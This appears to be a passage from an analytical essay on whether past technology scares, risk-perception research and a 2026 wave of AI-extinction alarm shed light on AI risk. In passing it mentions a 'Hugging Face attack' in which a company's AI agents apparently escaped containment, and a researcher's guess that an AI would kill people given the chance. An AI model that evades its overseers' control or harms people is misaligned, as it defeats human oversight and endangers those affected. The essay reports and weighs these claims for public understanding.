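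The year 2000 began quietly, but some systems failed. The American military briefly could not process images from some spy satellites. Monitoring equipment malfunctioned at nuclear plants in Japan, without endangering the public. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome.

A warning can look false because people heeded it, so the fact that little happened at Y2K does not prove that the alarm was foolish, though people who remember it often conclude that. Many call this the prevention paradox, although epidemiologists use the phrase for something else. One way to test whether the preparation mattered is to compare countries that did more of it with those that did less. Italy and Russia started late and spent much less than the United States, yet had few serious problems, which suggests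 that much of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from fixes that software companies had already made for others.

Engineers said at the time that many systems would malfunction unless someone repaired them, and the failures that did occur support this. Others said that planes would fall from the sky, which was probably never likely. Magid points out that most unrepaired computers would have kept working but shown the wrong date. It is still unclear whether the repairs were worth the money.

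People can use the prevention paradox to excuse any failed warning, so anyone who invokes it has to name something that could have prevented the harm. For Y2K, programmers can point to the code they changed. OpenAI can't credit the lack of serious misuse of GPT-2 to its decision to withhold the full version, because two students released a similar model before OpenAI released its own.

### Which alarms end up in the collections

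A few cases on each side cannot show how often alarms come true. Two well-known collections of cases seem to support opposite conclusions, largely because their compilers chose cases in opposite ways.

In 2001 the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* presented 14 histories of hazards that governments had once treated as harmless, including asbestos and CFCs. All 14 warnings were right, but the editors chose well-known hazards, so these cases don't show how often warnings are right in general. Most of the authors, including Farman, who wrote the chapter on ozone, had taken part in the events they described.

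The editors looked for cases where governments had acted on a warning that proved false, and invited industry representatives to suggest some. One suggestion was an American publication with about 25 examples. When the editors offered to include the strongest half dozen, the people who had recommended it decided the examples were not robust enough. The editors left the question open and mentioned Y2K as a candidate.

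The agency's second volume, in 2013, dealt with this gap. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched for cases that someone had described as a false alarm, a health scare or over-regulation, and asked experts for examples. They found 88 cases, most of them from four authors or pairs of authors. They checked each one against the conclusions of international scientific panels, then national agencies, and finally journal articles if there was no suitable panel review.

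They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science showed with at least "high confidence", a probability of 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. The totals for each verdict in their list are as follows.

| Verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
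| The evidence was still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The accepted false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease and swine flu. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes cancer in rats by a process that seems not to apply to people. The swine flu alarm began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at an American base fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. President Gerald Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously for mass vaccination. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but there was no epidemic. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease,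 six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The episode shows that experts can also raise false alarms, and that the response to one can cause deaths.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". That goes further than their evidence, because they count only fears that led to regulation, while the argument from past scares is about fears of any kind. Millions of parents worried that the MMR vaccine caused autism, and large studies found no link. This does not count as a false positive under their definition because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If all 11 cases without regulation were false alarms, the list would contain 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, with the other 45 unresolved or hard to classify.

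The number of real risks is disputed too. The review first appeared in a journal as Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that its criteria could count a risk as "real" without demonstrated harm, for example because scientists knew of no safe level of exposure. His objection has some merit, since the 28 include the flavouring MSG, which most food regulators consider safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

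The review's 88 cases are also not a fair sample of all alarms, because critics had already picked them out as false. The review is better evidence about the critics, who clearly included some true alarms by mistake. Their lists of false alarms included ozone depletion, global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, all of which are real by almost any reasonable criteria.

The best-known collection of mocked fears is Pessimists Archive, a website of old newspaper clippings about new inventions. Its stated purpose is to educate people about "technophobia and moral panics", and it thanks supporters who want to defend technological progress. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Andrew Ng have both cited it in connection with alarm about AI, and Steven Pinker has called it "invaluable", according to endorsements published by the site. The clippings show that intelligent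 people can fear harmless things, but they can't show how often fears are wrong, because such a collection has no obvious place for warnings that proved true.

People can also be wrong about the specific dangers of a technology but right that it will cause some harm. Magid admits that his 1994 guide to children's safety online focused on dangers that turned out to be rare and did not mention cyberbullying. Someone compiling past technology scares could count the guide as a false alarm or as an early warning.

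People may even count a nearly accurate forecast as a failure. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, dismisses the existential threat from AI after listing catastrophes that never came. It includes a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and contrasts this with 7 million deaths from Covid-19. That figure covers only the deaths countries officially reported, and the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years alone.

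A fair estimate would need a different method. Researchers could collect every warning about a technology in, say, the newspapers of 1950, without first checking which came true, and then trace the outcome of each. Nobody seems to have done this for technology as a whole.

### Is AI another such technology?

Even a perfect count would not prove the third premise, that AI is the same kind of thing as the technologies counted. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the likely outcome of a new one. AI belongs to many reference classes, and the estimate depends on which one is used.

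- Among new media that adults thought would corrupt children, such as comics and radio, most alarms now look exaggerated.
- Among industrial products that scientists had linked to illness, such as asbestos and lead, a good many warnings proved right.
- Among predictions that humanity was about to end, none has come true.
- Among earlier warnings about AI itself, the record is short and mixed, as the cases of GPT-2 and Mythos show.

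People tend to compare AI with the past scares that support the view they already hold. It is better to ask what made some alarms more reliable than others. Wertham's case against comics and the lawsuit over the collider rested on weak evidence, and specialists had good answers to the lawsuit. Deane, Henderson, Rowland and Molina had themselves examined the hazards they warned about and could explain how each caused harm. By this test, a concern about chatbots and children may belong with the scare over comics until someone produces better evidence, while the risk of AI agents breaking into computers belongs with the documented hazards.

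Existential risk from AI is harder to match to past scares. Many of the people who warn about it know the technology well, as did the atomic scientists and the biologists who raised concerns about recombinant DNA, and they describe how the harm could happen. But swine flu shows that experts with a plausible theory can be wrong, and experts on AI disagree with each other. None of the earlier technologies could plan or improve itself, which weakens the comparisons with comics and asbestos equally. Someone who thinks AI is unprecedented therefore cannot also use past warnings that proved true as strong evidence for this one.

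Whether warnings about AI have failed depends on what they predicted. Critics sometimes say they have, because companies keep releasing models and the world has not ended. But in 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton estimated that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2043. Those who called for a pause that year asked for caution, and most did not predict disaster by a particular date. Critics can fairly complain that a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, which is a good reason to prefer forecasts with dates.

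### A record kept by survivors

If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Historians will therefore always find that every such prediction has failed, whether the past dangers were tiny or large.

Physicists assessing the safety of particle colliders had to account for a bias in the evidence from cosmic rays. The Earth has survived cosmic rays, but as Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. They used the ages of planets to estimate the risk without this bias, and concluded that natural events of this kind destroy a planet like Earth less than once in a billion years. The survival of dense stars exposed to cosmic rays is also evidence without this bias, because people would still be alive to notice if distant stars were missing.

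Philosophers disagree about how much humanity's survival proves. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, humanity's survival is some evidence that the technologies it has invented so far were not extremely likely to destroy it. This seems right, but survival is much weaker evidence about a system that nobody has built yet.

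Smaller disasters and near misses leave a record, so they are more informative. Nuclear weapons have never ended civilisation, but governments have recorded several false alarms that could have led to a nuclear exchange. Someone who counts only the wars that happened would miss these.

### A worked example

Past scares can still give a starting estimate, which other evidence raises or lowers. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the collections.

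Suppose that 5 of 100 past alarms were true. With no other information, a new alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being true, and the odds are 5 to 95. Now suppose that investigators find some evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the danger is real as it is if the danger is not. They multiply the first number in the odds by ten:

(5 × 10) : 95 = 50 : 95

The probability that the alarm is true is then 50 ÷ (50 + 95), or about 34 per cent. The alarm is still probably false, so the original argument's conclusion holds, but few people would ignore a one-in-three chance of grave danger.

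The result depends heavily on both numbers.

| True alarms per 100 in the past | Evidence twice as likely if the danger is real | Evidence ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9% |
| 5 | 10% | 34% |
| 30 | 46% | 81% |

The choice of reference class determines the row, and the strength of the evidence about AI determines the column. People may disagree about either. Someone worried about loss of control might say that the Hugging Face attack was far more likely in a world where advanced AI escapes human control than in one where it doesn't. A sceptic might answer that careless security would have led to the same attack even if AI could never become an existential threat, so it hardly changes the odds. They can't settle that argument by looking at history, and would have to examine how the agents behaved and what that implies about more capable systems.

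A warning that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow suspected that water from a pump in Broad Street was spreading cholera. Most of the relevant scientists rejected his theory, and it took another 30 years for them to generally agree on which microbe caused the disease. The authorities nevertheless removed the pump's handle the day after he recommended it. As the European Environment Agency points out, if Snow had been wrong, removing the handle would only have angered and inconvenienced some residents.

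Acting on a false alarm can be expensive. The swine flu programme cost the American government more than $100 million, plus a similar amount in legal claims and costs. A false alarm may also make people trust the next warning less. Slowing the development of AI would probably cause far greater losses, because it could delay medicines and other benefits. A 5 per cent chance of extinction might still justify slowing it, though the same chance of a minor harm would not.

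## How fear of a technology spreads and fades

Few people work out the odds of a danger before they become afraid of it. Four theories from psychology and social science help to explain the alarm of September 2026. One concerns the kinds of hazard that frighten people, and the other three concern how fear spreads between people and why some groups resist it.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on scales such as how new they were and how many people they could kill at once. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) reported that most of these ratings reflected two factors. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people feel they can't control it, if it could kill many at once, and if some people bear the danger while others get the benefits. It scores high on "unknown" if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood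 by science or slow to show its effects.

The public judged risk mainly by how much they dreaded something, while experts' ratings followed the deaths they expected each year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the most dangerous, while experts ranked it 20th.

Human extinction caused by superintelligence would score very high on both factors, so we would expect many people to say they are worried about it, including people who think it unlikely, and polls find this. But dread does not explain the timing of this worry well, because superintelligence was just as dreadful in 2014, when Bostrom's book came out, as in 2026.

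Slovic's idea that an accident can act as a signal is a better explanation. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it cost the industry enormous sums because people saw it as a sign that reactors were not under control. A train crash that kills many people may cause less alarm because people understand trains. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody either, but it suggested that a leading company could not contain its own agents. Slovic did not think such reactions were foolish, since an accident in a poorly understood system reveals more about future accidents than one in a familiar system.

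### Signals, stations and ripples

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause great public concern. They borrowed their terms from communications engineering. In their account, an event sends out signals, such as news reports, images and official statements. Scientists, reporters, government agencies, campaigners and friends can all act as "stations" that receive the signals, choose some, add an interpretation and pass them on.

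In this framework, a large volume of information can raise concern even if it is accurate, and so can open disagreement between experts, dramatic language and powerful symbols. The public's response has ripple effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules. These may spread from the company involved to its whole industry, and sometimes to other technologies. People and organizations that pass on information about a risk can also make it seem smaller, so the framework covers neglected dangers as well as exaggerated ones.

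If this is right, the same warning about AI can have very different effects depending on who passes it on. Trying to reassure people may also backfire, because a president who calls a danger a hoax prompts new press coverage of it.

However, the framework is hard to test, because you can nearly always find a station that seems to explain whatever the public did. The metaphor also implies that a signal has a correct strength, which nobody knows for existential risk.

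### Availability cascades

In a 1999 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "availability cascades". People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Each time someone talks about a danger, it comes to mind more easily for others, so more people believe in it and talk about it.

Some people join a cascade because they know little about the subject and take other people's belief as evidence. Others go along to protect their reputation, since doubters may look callous or ignorant. "Availability entrepreneurs" are activists, journalists or politicians who try to start a cascade. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. They thought the national alarm about it in the late 1970s went well beyond the evidence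 of harm to residents.

A crowd can follow the evidence and still be wrong, as in this example based on economists' models of cascades. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or unreal, and each person has a private hint that is right two times out of three. People give their opinions in turn, and the first two say the danger is real. The third person's hint suggests that it isn't, but two hints outweigh one, so she agrees with the others. Everyone after her does the same, and the public never learns what their hints were.

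If the first two people disagree, their hints cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. Any pair has a 4 in 9 chance of both being right and a 1 in 9 chance of both being wrong, so the chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is:

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

The crowd is wrong one time in five, however large it is. But if a thousand people each reported their own hint, the majority would almost certainly be right.

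Cascades can also spread dismissal. For years, people who voiced worry about extinction from AI risked looking silly, so others had a reason to keep quiet. Coxon told the Hindustan Times, in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, that he was just saying in public what AI researchers discuss privately. If he is right, some people who seemed newly afraid in September had been afraid for longer and had stopped hiding it.

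A 2023 survey provides some evidence for this. In it, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Many researchers were therefore already concerned, although most gave figures well below Hubinger's.

### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues argue that people adopt beliefs about risk that fit the values of their group. They place people on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian (putting the group's needs first). Individualists who respect hierarchy tend to doubt dangers that would justify restrictions on business, while egalitarian communitarians tend to believe in them. People may lose friends by disagreeing with them about climate change, whereas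 being wrong about it does them little harm as individuals.

In an experiment published in 2009, Kahan's team asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. People who received no information gave similar answers whatever their values, but those who read a balanced account of the risks and benefits divided along cultural lines. In a later study of about 1,500 Americans, the disagreement between the two cultural groups over climate change was greatest among people who were good with numbers and scientific facts.

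On this theory, Americans should disagree more about AI as they learn more about it, particularly once leading politicians take sides. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives over extinction risk fits this. But AI is not clearly a liberal or a conservative issue. Individualists usually dislike restrictions on business, but regulating AI restricts large technology companies, which many conservatives distrust. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in the same month that Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift*.

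### How one resignation became world news

Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon. Fortune (2026) compared how many views their posts drew on X. When Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about his resignation from Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's thread passed 100 million within days and later 170 million. X counts how often a post appears on a screen, not how many people read or believe it, but these differences are too large to be explained by the counting method.

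Coxon was less well known than the others. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, had told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith in the company's ability to make responsible decisions. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* mentions Saunders and Sharma, and says Coxon's message broke through "for whatever reason".

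One likely reason is the news that came before it. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He says the Hugging Face attack and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI dried the ground. People had also become angry about data centres and lost jobs. In Slovic's terms, Coxon told people what the summer's accidents signalled.

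Another is that Hubinger, a prominent insider, backed Coxon. Hubinger's post drew 41 million views and, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), made the warning "vastly more explosive". Hubinger had been saying similar things for years. In a 2022 talk, he guessed that an AI given the chance to kill people would do so. By 2026, however, Anthropic was worth $965 billion, and Hubinger's agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled junior. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, admits the original thread made little impression on him because he had heard it all before.

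Coxon also had help. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story ready when he posted. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that supports Sacks's view of the affair, says the paper published it 18 minutes before the thread and that three AI safety advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon told the Washington Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026).

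Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, later reported that a communications firm with clients in the AI safety community had worked with Coxon. It cited two unnamed people and an email of 9 September in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. On the same day, a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, and he answered, "Not at all." If the report is accurate, that answer is hard to defend. But the firm sent the email the day after the thread, so it does not show that the firm planned the resignation. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the report does not challenge what Coxon said about AI.

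Sacks takes the speed of the response as proof that an advocacy network, rather than ordinary curiosity, spread the message. Lambert, who considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, sees "opportunistic media coordination" but no mass campaign, and points out that nobody involved knew the thread would travel so far. Lambert's reading fits the evidence better. Advocates can account for the first hour of the response, but after that millions of strangers had to find the story worth sharing, and advocates had wanted this kind of attention for years without getting it.

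The later stages look much like a cascade. By the next afternoon, senators were quoting Coxon, the singer Sheryl Crow had mentioned him on Instagram, and the celebrity news site TMZ had asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction. Few of the people who passed on the warning could have checked it, but some who joined in had expertise. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher long known for expecting gradual progress, said he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported.

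A single case cannot show how much each cause contributed. The most useful comparison is with Sharma, who left the same company only seven months earlier. The main changes in between were the summer's incidents, a serving colleague's endorsement and the organised publicity.

### Testing the message

Two studies directly measured how people respond to warnings about AI. One of them, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), compared an audience's anonymous answers before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who put counterarguments to him, before the audience asked questions.

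About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, so the median overstates the change. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

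The effect depended on how much people already knew, by their own account.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The changes are too lopsided to be chance, but the study had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and felt they should agree. Nobody measured whether the effect lasted, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The audience had also chosen to attend and was already far more worried than AI researchers were in 2023. Well-informed people may have shifted less because they had already taken the arguments into account, or because they knew the objections. The study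 included only ten experts, two of whom changed their answers, so it provides almost no evidence about experts.

The other study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested short messages to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. In October 2025 the team showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes (three per theme), and asked which in each set was most compelling and which was least. Each person judged 15 sets, so they saw each message about three times.

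Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, and then inequality and mental health. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Each theme had only three wordings, so one message about a chatbot therapist did badly enough to pull down the whole mental health theme.

The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still move many people. Choosing a compelling sentence in a survey is also much easier than writing to a senator. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of losing one as a political problem. The researchers take existential risk seriously, and they recommend talking about jobs and children partly to build support for laws that would reduce that risk. Their finding is more credible because it was unwelcome to them, but critics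 could fairly ask whether campaigners should lead with jobs and children when their main concern is existential risk.

The events of September don't necessarily contradict this result. A warning of extinction drew more attention than any message about jobs had, but the study was about what would make people act, and a post can hold people's attention without doing that. The study also took place nine months before the Hugging Face attack, when loss of control was more abstract.

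### Why fear fades

Warnings of extinction filled the news in 2023. By March 2026, people had moved on and started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Measured levels of worry stayed fairly steady over those years, so the change was mostly a drop in attention.

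Habituation, a weaker response to something that keeps recurring, is one cause. Researchers at Brigham Young University scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, but it dropped less if the warning's appearance kept changing. This effect may have helped Coxon's thread, which repeated an old message but came from a new and unexpected person.

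Fear can also fade because people feel helpless. The communication researcher Kim Witte argued in 1992 that frightened people address a danger if they think they can do something about it, and otherwise try to control their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. A 2015 review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, which combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people, supports part of this. Frightening messages changed attitudes and behaviour modestly on average, and they worked better when they told people what to do. But the review found no conditions in which they reliably backfired. Most of the studies concerned things people can do for themselves, such as seeing a doctor, whereas nobody can prevent superintelligence on their own.

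The Seismic researchers add that reminders of death make people defensive. This explanation is weaker, because Many Labs 4, a large attempt to replicate a classic experiment behind it, did not find the effect.

People may also stop listening after too many false alarms. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test, because about three in four have been false alarms and the rate differs from place to place. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from more than 20,000 tornadoes. Where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 per cent higher. This suggests that people had become slower to take shelter, though the casualty records do not show what anyone did.

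Surveys have produced conflicting results. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, though residents had little idea of their county's actual rate. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues reported four surveys of 4,162 people in the American south-east. The actual rate did not predict whether people would take shelter, and those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to do so. The cry-wolf effect therefore seems real in some places but is not inevitable.

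False alarms may work differently for AI. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, so everyone can see whether it was false. Most warnings about superintelligence have no date, so each listener decides when to stop waiting. Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade" is an exception. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, many people will treat his warning as a false alarm, even though he was describing what AI researchers believe could happen, not predicting that it would.

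### From fear to action

Most people who fear AI do nothing about it. Some join groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. In September 2025 a protester went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. After Coxon's resignation, PauseAI's head, Maxime Fournes, told supporters that this was the kind of chance they had dreamed of.

A few opponents of AI have damaged property, including at a data centre in Amsterdam and a research institute in Montreal. People oppose AI for many reasons, so these attacks are poor evidence of what fear of extinction leads people to do.

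The clearest case of alleged violence over existential risk is an attack on Altman's home in San Francisco before dawn on 10 April 2026. According to the authorities, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb that set fire to an outside gate. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was injured.

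Daily Sabah's *Man attacking home of OpenAI boss charged with attempted murder* (2026) reports that, according to the federal complaint, police found the suspect with kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning". The document advocated killing, discussed "our impending extinction", and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

California prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and federal prosecutors charged him with firearm and explosives offences (Associated Press, in Newsmax, *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home*, 2026). He entered no plea at his first appearance. On 8 July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). No court had yet ruled on the allegations.

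Two days after the petrol bomb, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the same house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* gives no motive, so there is no basis for counting the incident as an attack over AI.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" for the petrol bomb. There is some support for this, as the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an online account in the suspect's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A link is also plausible because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that violence against them is self-defence.

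Campaigners reply that they ask for laws and treaties. PauseAI said that the suspect had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, both condemned the attack. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* noted that nobody knew what had moved the suspect from talk to violence. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". In 2023 he had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

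Both sides may be partly right about the cause. In an October 2026 poll, a third of American adults, which would be close to 90 million people, saw a high risk of extinction. Almost none of them have attacked anyone, so the belief alone is clearly not enough to make a person violent. But if it moved even one in ten million of them to violence, there would be about nine attackers. A warning can therefore leave nearly everyone who hears it nonviolent and still contribute to an attack.

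Under American law, speakers are guilty of incitement only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A book that argues for an international treaty falls far short of that standard. People who warn of extinction still have some responsibility for how they do it. They can state their uncertainty, avoid describing individual executives as murderers and say plainly that violence is wrong. But Lehane's complaint gives them no reason to keep quiet about a danger they believe is real.

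## Experts who warn about their own field

Coxon and Hubinger drew attention partly because they had helped build the kind of system they feared. Scientists have warned about their own work before, most famously over the atomic bomb and genetic engineering. People tend to trust such warnings because the speakers know the subject and seem to be arguing against their own interests. But experts in one field read the same papers, work for the same employers and influence one another, so agreement among a hundred of them may be much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions.

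In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described how groups of experts come to shape policy. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Haas thought governments rely on such groups when a problem is new and technical and officials are unsure what to do. His cases included the scientists who pressed for limits on CFCs.

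Experts can meet this definition and still be wrong. They can use their shared standards to correct each other's mistakes, but they may all overlook a mistake in the standards themselves.

Someone also has to decide who counts as an expert. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for how scientists describe their work to set it apart from other activities. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and based on observation when comparing it with religion, but stressed its theory and its indifference to practical use when comparing it with engineering. Gieryn found that scientists draw such boundaries to take over another profession's territory, to exclude rivals as amateurs or frauds, and to stop outsiders from controlling their research.

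### The atomic scientists

The scientists who built the atomic bomb first tried privately to influence how it was used. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck advised the American government not to use it against Japan. The committee's report, written largely by Eugene Rabinowitch, warned that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret indefinitely and predicted a nuclear arms race. The next month 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard that asked President Harry Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him.

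After Hiroshima, atomic scientists appealed to the public. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, founded in 1946, brought together physicists who had supported the bombing and the few who had opposed it, according to The Wilson Quarterly. Many scientists campaigned for the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, under which an international authority would control the dangerous parts of atomic energy so that no country could secretly build a bomb.

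Boyer (1998) shows in *Fallout* that the campaigners used fear deliberately, expecting it to produce a mass demand to abolish atomic weapons. In January 1946, Collier's magazine published an article by the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey that began, "I write this to frighten you. I'm a frightened man, myself." The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background".

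Magazines went further. In 1947 Reader's Digest described an imaginary explosion that spread radioactive mist over New York and left 389,101 people dead or missing. One of its editors asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to help with a similar article and said he wanted it to be as sensational as the facts allowed, meaning facts "which are true or which could be true".

Some people who shared the scientists' aims disliked the campaign. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what countries could achieve by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford complained that the louder the campaigners shouted, the harder they were to hear. David Lilienthal, who had given his name to the plan and by 1947 chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said that campaigners could not count on fear to help their cause. He also had a tactical reason to say so, since his job included promoting peaceful uses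 of atomic energy.

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on international control. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Time quoted Urey as saying, "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right." In January 1950 Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and most Americans supported him. A year later Rabinowitch wrote that the campaign had left people "half-educated", because they had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best way out.

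Boyer goes further and traces the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of the early Cold War to the terror scientists had encouraged. This is probably too strong. He himself mentions other causes, including Soviet policy and anti-communism at home, and Truman would have had reason to build a hydrogen bomb after the Soviet test even if Urey had written nothing. But the campaign clearly didn't produce the policy its organisers wanted. Boyer, who took part in the antinuclear movement of the 1980s, offered this history as a caution to his own side.

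The atomic scientists were right about the danger but misjudged how frightened people would react. People who warn about AI face a similar problem, because a government that believes superintelligence will be immensely powerful may try to build it before its rivals do.

### Activism and apathy

Americans' concern about nuclear weapons rose again from 1954, when hydrogen bomb tests began to spread radioactive fallout around the world. It collapsed after 1963, when the superpowers agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, reports 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up. Yet the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the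 five years after 1963, all of them underground, than in the five years before.

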